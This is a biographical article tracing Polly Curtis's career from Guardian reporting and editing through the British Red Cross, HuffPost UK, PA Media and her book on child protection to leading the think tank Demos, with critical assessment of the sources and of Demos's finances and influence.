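# Polly Curtis: from Guardian journalism to chief executive of Demos

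## Reporting and editing at the Guardian, and the move to the British Red Cross

Polly Curtis is a British journalist and editor who now runs Demos, a London think tank that researches public policy and tries to persuade governments and parties to adopt its proposals. Demos is a charity founded in 1993. It describes itself in *Cabinet Secretary’s lecture on the future civil service* (2026) as cross-party, meaning it works with politicians from several parties and has ties to none.

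Curtis came to that job from journalism, mostly at the Guardian, the national daily newspaper. *Polly Curtis*, an author page from the publisher Little, Brown, lists sixteen years at the Guardian but gives no start or end date. The latest Guardian work in any of her biographies is the planning for the EU referendum of June 2016, which suggests she joined in about 2000.

### From health and education to the lobby

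Curtis started by reporting on public services. The International Journalism Festival's *Polly Curtis*, a speaker's biography from a later job, has the fullest list of her posts: health correspondent, education editor, Whitehall correspondent, deputy national editor and digital editor. Other biographies add social affairs to her early reporting. Since May 2022 she has been on the board of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about government departments and the NHS in England. The ombudsman's own *Polly Curtis* describes a constant interest in "how the state's powers impact ordinary people". Official biographies written years later tend to find a pattern in a career, but Curtis did report on schools, hospitals and social services, where most people deal with the state, before she moved to Westminster.

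The move took her into the lobby, the accredited political reporters at Westminster with special access to Parliament and government briefings. She covered central government and the civil service, known as Whitehall after the London street of ministries. NHS ConfedExpo's *Polly Curtis*, a conference biography, gives her title as "Whitehall Editor", while the Orwell Foundation's *Polly Curtis* gives it as "Whitehall correspondent". The foundation took its text from the Guardian while Curtis still held the job, so "Whitehall correspondent" is the more reliable title.

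Sources also give two titles for Curtis's next post. Mayhew's 2017 report for the trade publication Press Gazette, *Former Guardian digital editor Polly Curtis named new Huffpost UK editor-in-chief*, says that she was deputy national editor and helped to run the newsroom, while Little, Brown lists her as "News Editor". These are probably the same job, since the International Journalism Festival describes her background "as a news editor and reporter" and then gives her actual title as deputy national editor.

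| Biography or report | Reporting | Whitehall | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orwell Foundation | Health, social affairs, education | Whitehall correspondent | None given |
| International Journalism Festival | Health correspondent, education editor | Whitehall correspondent | Deputy national editor, digital editor |
| Little, Brown | Education editor | Whitehall correspondent | News editor, digital editor |
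| NHS ConfedExpo | Health, social affairs, education | Whitehall editor | Digital editor |
| Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | Reporter | None given | News editor, digital editor |
| Mayhew | None given | None given | Deputy national editor, digital editor |

None of the six dates the individual posts. The firmest evidence for when Curtis was at Westminster comes from a blog.

### Reality Check

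During her Whitehall years, the Guardian seconded Curtis to write Reality Check, a daily blog that fact-checked the biggest news stories. The Orwell Foundation, which awards prizes for political writing, lists ten posts she submitted, at least one of which is about a row from October 2011.

Fact-checking as a separate kind of journalism was fairly new in Britain at the time. *Fact-checking, False Balance and ‘Fake News’*, an academic chapter comparing British and American practice, contrasts it with the usual coverage of political disputes, in which a reporter quotes one side accurately and finds an opponent to disagree. This protects the reporter against charges of bias, because whoever made a statement remains responsible for its truth, but it leaves readers to guess which side is right. Daily news reporters do verify facts, but according to interviews with Canadian journalists cited in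 the chapter, they mostly check names, dates and other small facts that are easy to confirm, and give larger, vaguer assertions less scrutiny. Fact-checkers judge those larger assertions, so their work is more open to complaints of editorialising than ordinary news is. The chapter describes fact-checking as more modest and cheaper than investigative reporting.

Curtis's list shows that the blog took a broad view of what could be fact-checked. Whether the BBC had dropped the terms BC and AD is a question with a definite answer. "Who's telling the truth in the public sector pension row?" addresses the kind of two-sided argument that conventional reporting leaves open. "Government austerity cuts: are the rich or poor hit hardest?" is harder to answer, since the result can depend on whether losses are counted in pounds or as a share of income. Another post, on what would happen if Greece left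 the euro, deals with forecasts, which, as the chapter points out, cannot have the certainty of facts. Two more are about causes: why the coalition government was losing women voters, and why so few children were being adopted.

Curtis chose the posts on this list for a prize, so they may not be typical of her daily blog. Those on pensions, cuts and adoption fit the later description of her as a journalist preoccupied with state power, but those on wind farms and on whether children are born with gender preferences do not. She returned to the state's dealings with families a decade later in a book on child protection.

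One of the ten posts examines whether owning a cat can be grounds for appeal against deportation, a question raised by Theresa May's speech to the Conservative Party conference in October 2011. May, then Home Secretary, cited a Bolivian man whose pet cat had supposedly helped him stay in Britain as an example of judges misapplying the Human Rights Act. The Daily Mail, one of the papers that had first reported the story in 2009, supported her. *Catgate* (2011), by the independent fact-checking organisation Full Fact, shows what checking the same claim involved.

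The Mail had obtained the original tribunal ruling and announced that it proved May right. In the ruling, the judge wrote that the couple's decision to get a cat together, Maya, reinforced his view of the quality of their family life. The Home Office appealed, and the cat was found "immaterial". The deciding factor was a Home Office policy on the unmarried partners of people settled in the United Kingdom, which officials had failed to apply to this man. The Home Office conceded the mistake. The judiciary had explained this in a public statement in 2009, two years before the speech.

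A reporter who only checked whether the judgment mentioned a cat, or who quoted May and the Mail correctly, would therefore have confirmed the story. Disproving it took the appeal ruling and some understanding of immigration policy. That account is Full Fact's work, not Curtis's, but it gives a fair idea of the material a daily fact-checking blog had to deal with, and how quickly.

### The digital editorship

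As digital editor, Curtis went from writing to organising. Mayhew credits her with leading the Guardian's online plans for the Scottish independence referendum of September 2014, the general election of May 2015 and the EU referendum of June 2016. She also led live coverage of the Paris and Brussels terror attacks.

Covering a vote and covering a terror attack were rather different jobs. The date of a referendum or an election is known well in advance, so an editor can decide ahead of time who will write through the night, what readers will see before any results arrive, and how to display the results. Editors could not simply reuse the same plans for both kinds of vote, because a general election is 650 separate contests, while a referendum is decided by a single total. An editor cannot prepare this way for a terror attack. The coverage has to be assembled while the facts are still coming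 in, and some of the early reports will turn out to be wrong.

The live blog is used for both. It is a single web page where journalists post short, timestamped entries as events develop. *Live Blogging*, a textbook chapter that uses the Guardian among its examples, reports surveys in which readers rated live blogs as more balanced or more factual than traditional articles, citing the range of opinions, the neutral tone and the links to sources and supporting documents. One study found that readers were more than twice as likely to take part in a live blog as in other types of article, although no other research had confirmed the figure when the chapter was written. The chapter treats speed as both an advantage and a risk. A blog like Reality Check could wait for the appeal ruling, but the editor of a live blog on the night of an attack has to publish within minutes and decide how much uncertainty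 to pass on to readers.

It is difficult to judge how well the Guardian's plans worked. The International Journalism Festival and Mayhew describe what Curtis led but give no audience figures, and both were introducing her to people who had reason to be impressed. They agree on the three votes and the live coverage, and they establish that by 2016 she was responsible for how a large newsroom handled its biggest events online.

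### The British Red Cross in 2017

Curtis then briefly left journalism to become director of media at the British Red Cross, a charity that helps people in emergencies. She moved after the planning for the EU referendum and no later than June 2017. The job put her on the other side of the kind of story she had been covering, since an organisation that responds to a disaster must answer reporters' questions and also tell the people affected where to go for help.

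Four emergencies followed within a month. A suicide bomber attacked a concert at Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017. Attackers killed people on and around London Bridge on 3 June. Fire destroyed Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, on 14 June. On 19 June, a man drove a van into worshippers near a mosque in Finsbury Park. The British Red Cross's *Harnessing the power of kindness for communities in crisis* calls the series "unparalleled in peacetime in this country".

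The charity was most heavily involved in the response to the Grenfell Tower fire. On Saturday 17 June, Theresa May, by then Prime Minister, admitted that the first official support for families had been "not good enough". Two days later, Civil Society's *British Red Cross ‘stepping up role’ at Grenfell Tower* (2017) reported that the Red Cross was co-ordinating support for those affected. The British Red Cross (2018) later stated in a press release that more than 630 volunteers had helped over 1,700 people, and described the year's work as one of its largest responses in the United Kingdom since the Second World War.

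The charity's work in the 2017 emergencies went well beyond relief supplies, according to its presentation to a meeting in Kensington and Chelsea, the borough where Grenfell Tower stands (British Red Cross, 2018). Its people went with bereaved relatives to the mortuary, traced missing people and gave emotional support. They also helped raise over £30 million, partly through events such as a benefit concert in Manchester. At Grenfell, the charity had a place in Gold Command, the group in strategic charge of the response. Its tasks there included managing public information in the aftermath, which is the listed work closest to a media director's responsibilities.

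Little is on record about what Curtis personally did. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2022) lists among its evidence an email she sent to the charity's strategic communications team at 23:05 on Sunday 18 June 2017, between May's admission and the Finsbury Park attack. The email shows that Curtis was directly involved while the Red Cross was taking on its larger role, and it is better evidence of that than the biographies because it dates from that week.

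Curtis has left little account of what she learned from the work. Mayhew's 2018 interview with her, *Huffpost UK editor Polly Curtis*, was about newsrooms and audiences. A colleague at the charity set out lessons from Grenfell in an essay for NPC, a consultancy and think tank for the charity sector. The essay described a tension between the Red Cross's formal role in support of the authorities and its independence, which is one of its founding principles. Its leaders had to decide when to say openly that an official response was failing. Trust was also a problem, because in a community as diverse as the one around Grenfell, the words "British" and "Cross" in the organisation's name could give people the wrong idea of what it was. Curtis would have had reason to think about both problems.

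Her next employer, the news website HuffPost, saw her time at the Red Cross as a qualification. When Lydia Polgreen, its global editor-in-chief, announced Curtis as editor of the British edition, she mentioned Curtis's "experience of working with communities all over the UK" alongside her record in newsrooms. Curtis started in September 2017, three months after the fire.

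## HuffPost UK, Tortoise, PA Media and a book on child protection, 2017 to 2022

Curtis was the third editor of HuffPost UK, a free site that had more than 40 staff when she took over. It had launched in 2011 as the British edition of an American site, with a staff of six. Mayhew reported that HuffPost had 17 national editions at the time and claimed 170 million readers a month worldwide. Shortly before she took over, in June 2017, the American telecoms company Verizon had merged AOL, HuffPost's owner, with Yahoo to form a new company called Oath.

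Free sites like HuffPost UK needed large audiences to sell advertising, and many of their readers came from Facebook links. In January 2018 Facebook said it would show users more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. The International Journalism Festival credits Curtis with a new strategy for a "post-Facebook age", but gives no figures for the traffic HuffPost UK lost. According to PA Media Group's *Polly Curtis appointed Managing Director of PA Media* (2020), she also restructured the team, oversaw the site's commercial business and set up controls on branded content (articles that advertisers pay for).

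### The "unnewsed"

Curtis said in a Press Gazette podcast interview on 28 June 2018 that her editorial aim was to reach the "unnewsed", her word for people who follow no news brand and have no guide through digital media (*Huffpost UK editor-in-chief Polly Curtis*, 2018). Mayhew's write-up of the interview quotes her as saying that the "democratic deficit" lay with people who felt that news was not for them. She also thought that much of the threat to journalism came from people losing their connection with news.

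She had no plans for a paywall, because charging would exclude the readers she wanted to reach. She said the spread of paywalls elsewhere had influenced her choice of mission.

Curtis also wanted scoops "that make everyone else turn around and look". She hired Jess Brammar, acting editor of the BBC programme Newsnight, as head of news. Kakar wrote in *BBC Newsnight's Jess Brammar joins Huffpost UK as head of news* that Brammar's task was "doubling down" on original journalism. Emma Youle, a winner of the Paul Foot Award for investigative reporting, became special correspondent. Aasma Day, an investigative reporter at the Lancashire Post, took a new job covering the north of England, which replaced a reporting post in London.

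The two aims conflicted, because a scoop of that kind impresses other journalists and their readers rather than the unnewsed. Curtis seems to have known this, because she said that part of her wanted to "shrug that off" and cover what people cared about, even if rival reporters did not see it as competitive. She judged stories partly by traffic, since she saw no point in journalism that nobody read, and partly by whether other outlets followed them or MPs debated them. None of those measures could show whether HuffPost UK was reaching the unnewsed, since a visit counts the same whether or not the reader already follows the news.

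### A week in Birmingham

The biggest experiment was HuffPost Listens, for which Curtis moved all 45 journalists to a public newsroom in Birmingham's Bullring shopping centre from 2 to 8 July 2018. In HuffPost UK's *HuffPost Listens*, she suggested that people might distrust the media because of fake news or because journalists had misjudged Trump and Brexit, but also that reporters were spending too little time among the people they wrote about. The idea came from HuffPost's American staff, who had toured the United States in a converted bus. In Birmingham the team also gathered stories at a railway station, the town hall and a branch of Marks & Spencer. Curtis hired a local journalist, Amardeep Bassey, to stay on after the others left.

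In "listening circles", which were unusual for a newsroom, people with experience of subjects such as housing or parenting talked to one another while journalists listened and reported none of it. One visitor said a temp agency had turned her away because it would not take workers with dreadlocks or braids, and the news team made that a lead story. In HuffPost UK's *'The News Has Skipped Us'*, some residents said that negative coverage had put them off reading news altogether, a problem that a free website does not solve.

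Basia Cummings, the news editor, said that the team published 82 articles and videos for the project and that the site's West Midlands audience rose by 110 per cent on average over the weekend. She gave no starting figure, and one weekend is too short to show whether the new readers came back. People who walk up to a newsroom with a story are also probably more interested in news than the unnewsed.

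Three months later, on 10 October 2018, Curtis left. Mayhew (2018) reported in *Huffpost UK seeks new editor after sudden exit of Polly Curtis* that staff did not know why and that Curtis said she could not comment. She had shared an advertisement for a job at the site that morning. In an email to staff, HuffPost's international director, Louise Roug, praised the Birmingham project and the hires, and thanked Curtis for leading the newsroom through a "not-always-easy period of change".

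Curtis's successor, Jimmy Leach, a former head of digital communications at Downing Street, was due to start in April 2019. Mayhew (2019) reported in *Digital media strategist Jimmy Leach joins Huffpost UK as new editor-in-chief* that Brammar took charge of editorial output. The free model did not support a newsroom as large as Curtis's for long. Shortly before 2022, Press Gazette put the staff at around 20 journalists, less than half the number she had taken to Birmingham.

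### The Cairncross Review

While she was at HuffPost UK, Curtis also advised the government on how to make journalism financially sustainable. In March 2018 the Culture Secretary, Matt Hancock, appointed Dame Frances Cairncross, an economist and former journalist, to review the future of high-quality news. Newspaper circulation had halved since 2001, and more than 200 local papers had closed since 2005. Curtis served unpaid on the eleven-member advisory panel, alongside newspaper executives, a media analyst and the head of the Advertising Association. According to the UK government's *Chair appointed to lead review of press sustainability in the UK*, the panel's role was only to advise, and Cairncross alone would decide the recommendations. Nothing on record connects Curtis to any particular recommendation.

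Cairncross published nine recommendations in February 2019. In the *Government response to the Cairncross Review* (2020), UK ministers accepted the analysis and supported most of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Government's answer, January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct between online platforms and news publishers | Agreed that codes may help; still assessing |
| Competition regulator to study online advertising | Study already under way |
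| Regulator to supervise platforms' efforts to promote reliable news | Agreed that platforms should do more; pointed to planned online safety rules |
| Media literacy strategy | Accepted; promised for summer 2020 |
| Ofcom, the media regulator, to examine the effect of BBC News on the market | Ofcom had published a review in October 2019 |
| Fund for innovation in public-interest news | Accepted; pilot already running |
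| Tax reliefs for online news and for local and investigative journalism | Extended business rates relief for local papers to 2025; others under consideration |
| Review and expand the BBC-funded scheme that pays local reporters to cover councils | Supported; left to the BBC |
| Institute for Public Interest News | Rejected |

Ministers rejected the institute because someone would have had to define "public interest" news, and they did not think government should do it. They argued that even an arm's-length body could look like interference with the press. The pilot fund had up to £2 million and gave grants to 19 of 178 applicants. In a later answer to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, ministers said they had removed VAT from electronic publications. The competition regulator had also finished its study and, like Cairncross, recommended codes of conduct.

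Removing VAT mainly helps publishers that charge their readers and does little for people who do not pay for news, the group Curtis went on to study.

### The Reuters Institute fellowship

After HuffPost, Curtis became a visiting fellow at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford University. The institute described her subject as the "democratic news gap" and how new business models could make access to news more unequal. She does not appear to have published a full research paper from the fellowship. The closest thing to a set of findings is an essay she wrote for the Financial Times in June 2019, while still a fellow.

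At the institute, Curtis (2019) wrote *The crisis of the "unnewsed" population*, which compared the unnewsed to the "unbanked", people who are cut off from much of ordinary life because they have no bank account. In Ofcom's data she found that people who said they followed no news were younger, poorer, less educated and less likely to be in work than people who said they followed it. Research at the institute had found that people of different classes used about the same number of news sources offline, but poorer people used significantly fewer online.

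Curtis argued that better-off readers tend to go straight to a news site or app they trust. Publishers with such readers can sell them subscriptions and spend the money on journalism for those who pay. Poorer readers rely more on whatever reaches them through social media, and free publishers, including HuffPost, were making cuts. She called the result a "self-reinforcing divide".

The class gap itself is well supported. Nieman Lab's *If you're poor in the UK you get less, worse news* (2018) reported the institute's finding that news was more unevenly distributed in Britain than income. But according to the same article, the BBC, whose website had no paywall, reached 92 per cent of British adults, so price cannot be the whole explanation. Curtis also cited a rise of 11 percentage points in the share of British people who actively avoided the news, but this is weaker evidence for her case.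 According to The Guardian's *How can we lure back all the people who avoid news?* (2019), the institute's researchers attributed the rise mainly to Brexit, and people who are sick of Brexit coverage may still be well informed.

### Tortoise and PA Media

By June 2019 Curtis was also an editor and partner at Tortoise, a "slow news" company that had launched that spring and relied on paying members. Her job included building an "inclusive" membership model and finding corporate sponsors. Charging members fitted awkwardly with her argument about paywalls, but her role seems to have been partly about widening access.

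Tortoise held open discussions called ThinkIns, and in June 2019 it announced that partner organisations would help it take them to schools, community centres and other places. Curtis, who was working on this network, told The Guardian that she wanted it "to ultimately inform our reporting". The Guardian column also cited James Robinson, an expert on news audiences, who thought it unclear whether this kind of outreach introduced journalists to new types of reader, and this is also unclear from the Birmingham figures.

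In June 2020 PA Media, the national news agency for the UK and Ireland, named Curtis as its managing director, starting that October. PA supplies text, pictures and video to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, and British media companies own most of its parent group. PA Media Group described a business role rather than an editorial one, in which Curtis was responsible for the agency's strategy and commercial growth, including selling information to companies and public bodies, and oversaw a content agency called Sticky Content. The announcement dates her Guardian posts to between 2001 and 2016. She had left PA by May 2022, when PHSO (2022) described the PA role as her most recent job.

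### *Behind Closed Doors*

On 3 February 2022 Virago published Curtis's book, *Behind Closed Doors: Why We Break Up Families – and How to Mend Them*. In it she investigates child protection in England and why the state takes so many children from their parents. Reporting restrictions in the family courts make this subject difficult for journalists. Curtis interviewed parents, social workers, lawyers, a judge, foster carers, adopters and children in care. She opens each chapter with one person's story and then turns to the research. One chapter follows Caitlin, who lost her children to adoption before she could get far enough away from domestic abuse. Another is about a birth mother and an adoptive mother who ended up raising children together.

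The book's central estimate comes from Mr Justice Keehan, a family court judge who chaired a working group on care cases. He told Curtis informally that as many as 27,000 of the 80,000 children in care, about a third, might not have needed removal if their families had received the right support at the right time. This was an experienced judge's rough upper guess, not a count. It does not mean that judges decided those cases wrongly, because a child may be in real danger by the time a case reaches court. Keehan's point was that help should have come earlier.

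Curtis also attributes family separations to problems that begin long before the hearing. Poverty, bad housing, isolation and domestic abuse make it harder for parents to keep children safe, and austerity left councils with less money for early help. Social workers then face crises that they have few ways to resolve except by removing the child. "Rather than fixing a housing issue," Curtis writes, "we remove a child." Fear of blame adds to the pressure. After the death of Peter Connelly, a toddler whose case brought fierce press attacks on social workers in 2008, leaving a child at home could seem the riskier choice for a social worker.

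She also finds prejudice about class, race and disability. In her account, the system concentrates on vulnerable women, often holds mothers responsible for their partners' violence, and ignores fathers. Families know this and no longer trust the system, which presumably makes them slower to ask for help.

*Behind Closed Doors*, a review by the Transparency Project, a charity that explains the family courts, shows that Curtis's argument is more qualified than her book's title suggests. She accepts that care saves some children's lives, and that the number of children in care has risen partly because society now defines abuse more broadly and tolerates less of it. She argues that the state both removes too many children from their families and leaves too many in danger, because it has lost the ability "to make the hardest decisions well".

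She proposes that the state support families early and through lasting relationships, with communities sharing the work. She describes existing projects that work this way, then offers a "thought experiment" in which community workers replace social workers, with more and better targeted funding. Similar ideas about prevention and relationships later appeared in Demos's work.

Reviewers mostly admired the reporting but were less sure about the proposed remedy. Anderson, who had grown up in care and worked around it for nearly twenty years, reviewed *Behind Closed Doors* for the Scottish Journal of Residential Child Care. He found the testimony powerful and familiar, but doubted that the political will existed for such a radical change. He disliked the word "mend" because he did not think it was anyone's job to repair a family. He also thought that Curtis gave too much space to Josh MacAlister,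 who was leading the government's review of children's social care, and too little to MacAlister's many critics.

In *Think of the Children*, a more critical piece for the Literary Review, Duckett objected to the picture of social workers taking children away, because only the police and the courts have the power to order it. The correction is fair but weakens the argument only slightly, since councils decide which cases to bring to court. Duckett's list of the situations social workers face is a bigger problem for Curtis's argument, as it includes a baby with an unexplained bruise and a teenager who sexually abuses a younger sibling. More money and better housing would not resolve cases like those, and a community worker who depends on a family's trust may be badly placed to investigate them.

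The Transparency Project's reviewer was much warmer and planned to send a copy to an MP, but found the passages on attachment theory and coercive control too compressed. The charity disclosed that its chair, the barrister Lucy Reed, appears in the book. A recommendation in Five Books' *Books by Polly Curtis* praised the book for explaining why the problem was so hard to solve without offering easy answers. The Orwell Foundation's *Behind Closed Doors* lists it as a finalist for the 2022 Orwell Prize for Political Writing.

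### Board posts

Curtis joined the board of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) on 9 May 2022, three months after the book came out. Complaints about council social care, the book's subject, go to a different ombudsman. She later became the board's senior independent member and was its interim chair from April to July 2025, according to PHSO's *Minutes of the Board Open Session meeting held on 17 September 2025* (2025). The organisation renamed itself the Public Service Ombudsman in September 2026.

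Curtis became a trustee of the Public Interest News Foundation on 16 March 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees PUBLIC INTEREST NEWS FOUNDATION*. The charity supports public-interest journalism, and ministers named it among the existing initiatives when they turned down Cairncross's proposed institute in 2020. Curtis is now its acting co-chair.

Curtis also helps distribute public money for local news as co-chair of a government fund's steering board. The government announced the fund in March 2026 as part of a local media plan that drew on the Cairncross Review, with £6 million in the first year and up to £6 million in the second (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Public Interest News Foundation welcomed the plan, but its commission on local news had asked for at least £15 million a year for ten years.

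## Appointment at Demos and the first strategy, 2022 to 2024

Curtis took charge of Demos in 2022, first as interim chief executive and then permanently. Some accounts incorrectly give the year as 2023.

Polly Mackenzie, the outgoing chief executive, left for University of the Arts London, which announced on 14 March 2022 that she would start in July (UAL, 2022). The ombudsman's register of board members' interests, headed 1 June 2022, listed Curtis as "Interim CEO" of Demos (PHSO, 2022). This is an updated version of the register, so the entry may have been added a little after that date. Companies House, the national register of companies, records that Curtis replaced Mackenzie as Demos's company secretary on 5 September 2022. A company secretary handles legal paperwork and need not run the organisation, but Mackenzie had also held both jobs.

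PHSO's *Register of Interests* (2023) no longer listed Curtis as "interim" on 1 April 2023, so she became permanent chief executive at some point in the ten months between the two registers. She had already restructured the leadership team in 2022, according to the trustees in Demos' *Financial Statements 31 December 2022*, who refer to her as a "new CEO".

### What Curtis inherited

Martin Jacques and Geoff Mulgan founded Demos in 1993, according to On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes. Mackenzie, a former Liberal Democrat adviser, had led Demos since 2018. She had been policy director to the Deputy Prime Minister in the 2010 to 2015 coalition government. *Polly Mackenzie*, a biography from the think tank IPPR, lists her main themes at Demos as the health of democracy, information and public sector reform.

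Curtis kept all three. Demos was also already in the habit of involving the public. During the pandemic, Mackenzie convened Renew Normal, which the Health Foundation's *Polly MacKenzie* describes as a national conversation about how Britain should change after Covid.

Demos was already arguing for relational public services, which are built on lasting relationships between staff and the people they serve rather than on separate transactions. Between February and May 2022 it published three reports with Capita, a company that runs outsourced services for government, applying the idea to local councils, employment support and policing. Curtis did not bring the idea to Demos, but she had reached a similar view of child protection in *Behind Closed Doors*.

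### "Be More Demos"

The trustees wrote that Curtis was committed to the existing aim of a "more collaborative democracy", and that the "significant shift" was in how to achieve it. Much of the change concerned funding. A think tank that depends on commissioned projects can easily end up researching whatever funders want to pay for. Under a plan called "Be More Demos", staff were supposed to decide what work would serve the organisation's purpose and then find funders for it. They did this for the 2022 party conferences, designing four events for the Conservative conference and four for Labour's before raising the money.

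Curtis moved responsibility for fundraising from staff across the organisation, including junior ones, to the senior team. Demos reported that success rates improved as a result, but did not give the rates. She also hired two directors. Lucy Bush came from the research consultancy BritainThinks to lead research and participation, and Andrew O'Brien came from Social Enterprise UK to lead policy and influence.

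All research now had to fit one of four areas: reforming public services, making the economy more inclusive, improving the internet and raising trust in democracy. The names changed several times over the next two years, but the subjects stayed much the same.

The first new source of income was a pair of event networks, one on public services and one on the internet. Eight funders, including Google, the employment services company Reed in Partnership and the accountancy body CIPFA, together paid £80,000 for 2023. That was about 6 per cent of the year's income, but the public services network also led to the partnerships behind a much larger programme, the Future Public Services Taskforce. By the end of 2023 Demos had five sources of income: research projects, party conferences, event networks, participation work for clients, and larger programmes.

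Having more funders makes a think tank less dependent on any one of them, but there is still a conflict of interest when a company pays for discussion of a market it works in, as Reed in Partnership did with public services.

### Income and output

| Year | Income | Reports published | Party conference events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £1.51m | Not given | Not given |
| 2021 | £1.43m | Not given | Not given |
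| 2022 | £1.13m | 22 | 8 |
| 2023 | £1.39m | 37 | 16 |
| 2024 | £1.78m | 44 | 20 |

In Demos' *Financial Statements 31 December 2024*, the chair, Dame Julie Mellor, measures growth under Curtis from 2022. Income rose by 57 per cent in the two years from then. But 2022 was a low year. A change of leader and the brief Truss government disrupted fundraising, and Mackenzie was in charge for about half the year. Income in 2024 was 18 per cent higher than in 2020. Consumer prices rose by more than that over the same four years, so Demos had recovered from a slump but was slightly smaller in real terms than in 2020.

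Demos's finances recovered in 2023. At the start of the year the trustees allowed Curtis to spend £200,000 of reserves on the transition and on senior staff. According to Demos' *Financial Statements 31 December 2023*, the charity spent none of it and added £48,421 to reserves, while the team grew from 14 people to 20. The same document gives the year's rise in income as 28 per cent, but the rise calculated from its figures is 23 per cent.

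The general election of July 2024 then interrupted the growth. Demos had been running more than 30 projects at once, and Curtis wrote that this was stretching capacity "to the limit". Funders put new projects on hold until they knew the election result. She responded by looking for fewer, larger grants from foundations.

The number of reports is a rougher measure than income. It counts a short briefing and a year's research as equal, and the trustees' list for 2022 has 25 titles, not 22. It is also a poor measure of Curtis's own writing. Of the 81 reports from 2023 and 2024, she is a named author of six, including one on open-source AI. From 2023, however, the chief executive had to check the quality of everything Demos published.

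Demos's claims about its influence warrant more caution than its financial figures, because the auditors checked the figures but stated that they gave no assurance on the rest of the annual reports, where the trustees describe what Demos achieved.

### Prevention and Martha's Rule

Curtis, O'Brien and Ben Glover, Demos's head of social policy, published *The Preventative State* in April 2023, with support from the charity Local Trust. They argued for a shift towards preventing social problems, which they thought required rebuilding the country's "local, social and civic foundations". Curtis had made the same case about families in her book.

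In October she and O'Brien followed it with a proposal for the public finances, written in partnership with the Health Foundation. Government budgets separate day-to-day spending, such as wages, from capital spending, such as buildings. Most preventive work, such as family support, counts as day-to-day spending, so it competes with emergencies for money and tends to lose. A council must find a place for a child in danger this week, but it can put off opening a family centre. Curtis and O'Brien wanted a third category for prevention, with money that departments could not move elsewhere.

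It is hard to decide which spending counts as prevention. A visit from a health worker may treat one problem and prevent another, and a department with a protected budget has a reason to relabel its existing work. O'Brien and the economist Anita Charlesworth discussed how to classify and track preventive spending in a 2024 paper.

Demos reported that four other research organisations, including the Institute for Government and the King's Fund, had cited *The Preventative State*, which is good evidence that specialists read it. A year later Demos wrote that the Treasury was modelling ways to assess preventive spending and that the Scottish government was considering new ways to fund it. Both are close to what Curtis and O'Brien had asked for, but neither is a protected budget.

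Martha's Rule went from proposal to policy much faster. It lets hospital patients and their families get an urgent review from a different medical team if they think a patient is getting worse and staff are not listening. It is named after Martha Mills, who died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Her mother, the Guardian editor Merope Mills, campaigned for the change.

Curtis wrote Demos's paper on the rule, published in September 2023, and presented the rule as a way to redress the balance of power between patients and medics. After sustained coverage on BBC Radio 4's Today programme, the Health Secretary, Steve Barclay, and his Labour shadow, Wes Streeting, both backed the rule. In February 2024 NHS England announced that hospitals would start introducing it that April.

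Mellor called this "the policy campaign of the year". Demos deserves some of the credit, since a written proposal gave ministers something definite to support. But a bereaved family had made the case in public before the paper came out, and few politicians would have wanted to oppose them, so the paper's separate effect is impossible to measure. Martha's Rule is the clearest case of the state adopting a proposal that Curtis herself wrote.

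### The Future Public Services Taskforce

The Taskforce was Demos's largest project on public services in these years and aimed to write a reform strategy for central government. Demos first dated the launch to August 2023 and later to the end of that year. The later date may refer to the launch paper, in which Glover argued that more money alone would not rescue public services.

Its advisers included Patricia Hewitt, a former Labour Health Secretary; Jonathan Slater, a former head of a government department; and Chris Naylor, a former chief executive of Barking and Dagenham Council. Naylor also wrote a Demos paper on what national government could learn from how his council had reformed its services.

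Glover proposed what he called "liberated" public services, in which central government would hand more power to local areas and staff would have more freedom to work out with each person what help they needed. Separate papers covered governance, accountability, funding and the workforce. Accountability is probably the hardest of these. A minister who frees local staff from national rules will still have to answer in Parliament when a service fails, and people in one town may get worse help than people in the next.

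Demos published the final recommendations, *The Reform Dividend*, at the end of 2024, and the Cabinet Office minister Georgia Gould spoke at the launch conference. Demos later wrote that a government strategy had "strongly echoed" its language on prevention, local power and services organised around people's lives. Similar language is weak evidence of influence, because these ideas had circulated for years. The Taskforce's funding paper, *Total Place+*, was named after a scheme the previous Labour government started in 2009.

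The same annual report makes a smaller claim that is easier to check. In July 2024 Demos proposed that every major government contract should include at least one performance target on social value, meaning a wider benefit to the community. The government's later Industrial Strategy required "at least one social value" target on jobs, opportunities or skills. This is better evidence of influence than a shared interest in prevention, because the proposal was specific and the wording is close.

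### The merger with Engage Britain

Demos merged with the charity Engage Britain on 1 November 2023, partly because Demos had long found it hard to raise money for work on democratic reform. Engage Britain specialised in participatory policy-making, which involves the public in designing policy, for example through citizens' assemblies or community conversations. The Hands Family Trust had supported the charity throughout its existence.

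According to Research Live's *Demos merges with Engage Britain*, the two charities hoped to increase their impact by "making the case for involving people in the decisions that affect their lives". Only two staff moved to Demos, but it also gained what the trustees called significant new funding. Engage Britain's chief executive, Miriam Levin, became director of participatory programmes.

The charities already had close ties. Engage Britain had announced in 2020 that Mellor, who chaired Demos then and still does, was joining its board. Mellor was also a trustee of Involve, another public participation charity. Curtis and Mellor began the merger talks in July 2023, about a year after Curtis arrived.

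The merger probably changed what Demos could do more than any other decision of these years. Under Mackenzie, Demos had recommended public participation, but it now had staff who had run the whole process and money for more of it. In 2024 it worked with the human rights group Liberty on a public discussion of the right to protest, and helped residents of Grimsby design a vision for the town's future.

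### Trustwatch

During the 2024 election campaign, Demos brought together a panel of 32 people and tracked how their trust in politics changed. The researchers, Billy Huband-Thompson, Dan Goss and Lucy Bush, called the method "citizens' conversations".

Trustwatch spoke to the same 32 people repeatedly, so researchers could ask what had changed someone's mind and check whether the change lasted, an advantage over a single poll. But the panel was too small to show how many voters felt the same way. Even if Demos had drawn the names at random from the whole electorate, any percentage would have had a margin of error of up to about 17 points either way. Measuring how common those views were would have required a large survey as well.

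After the election, Curtis, Goss and Huband-Thompson used the findings in a "playbook" for rebuilding trust, in which they argued that the new government's response was too narrow.

### The Citizens' White Paper

The Citizens' White Paper, written by Levin, Curtis, Sarah Castell and Hana Kapetanovic, was the main result of the merger. It addressed a plan to the government and took its name from the white papers governments use to set out their own policy plans. Demos designed the project at the end of 2023, partly with Engage Britain's money, and published the paper in July 2024, the month Labour took office.

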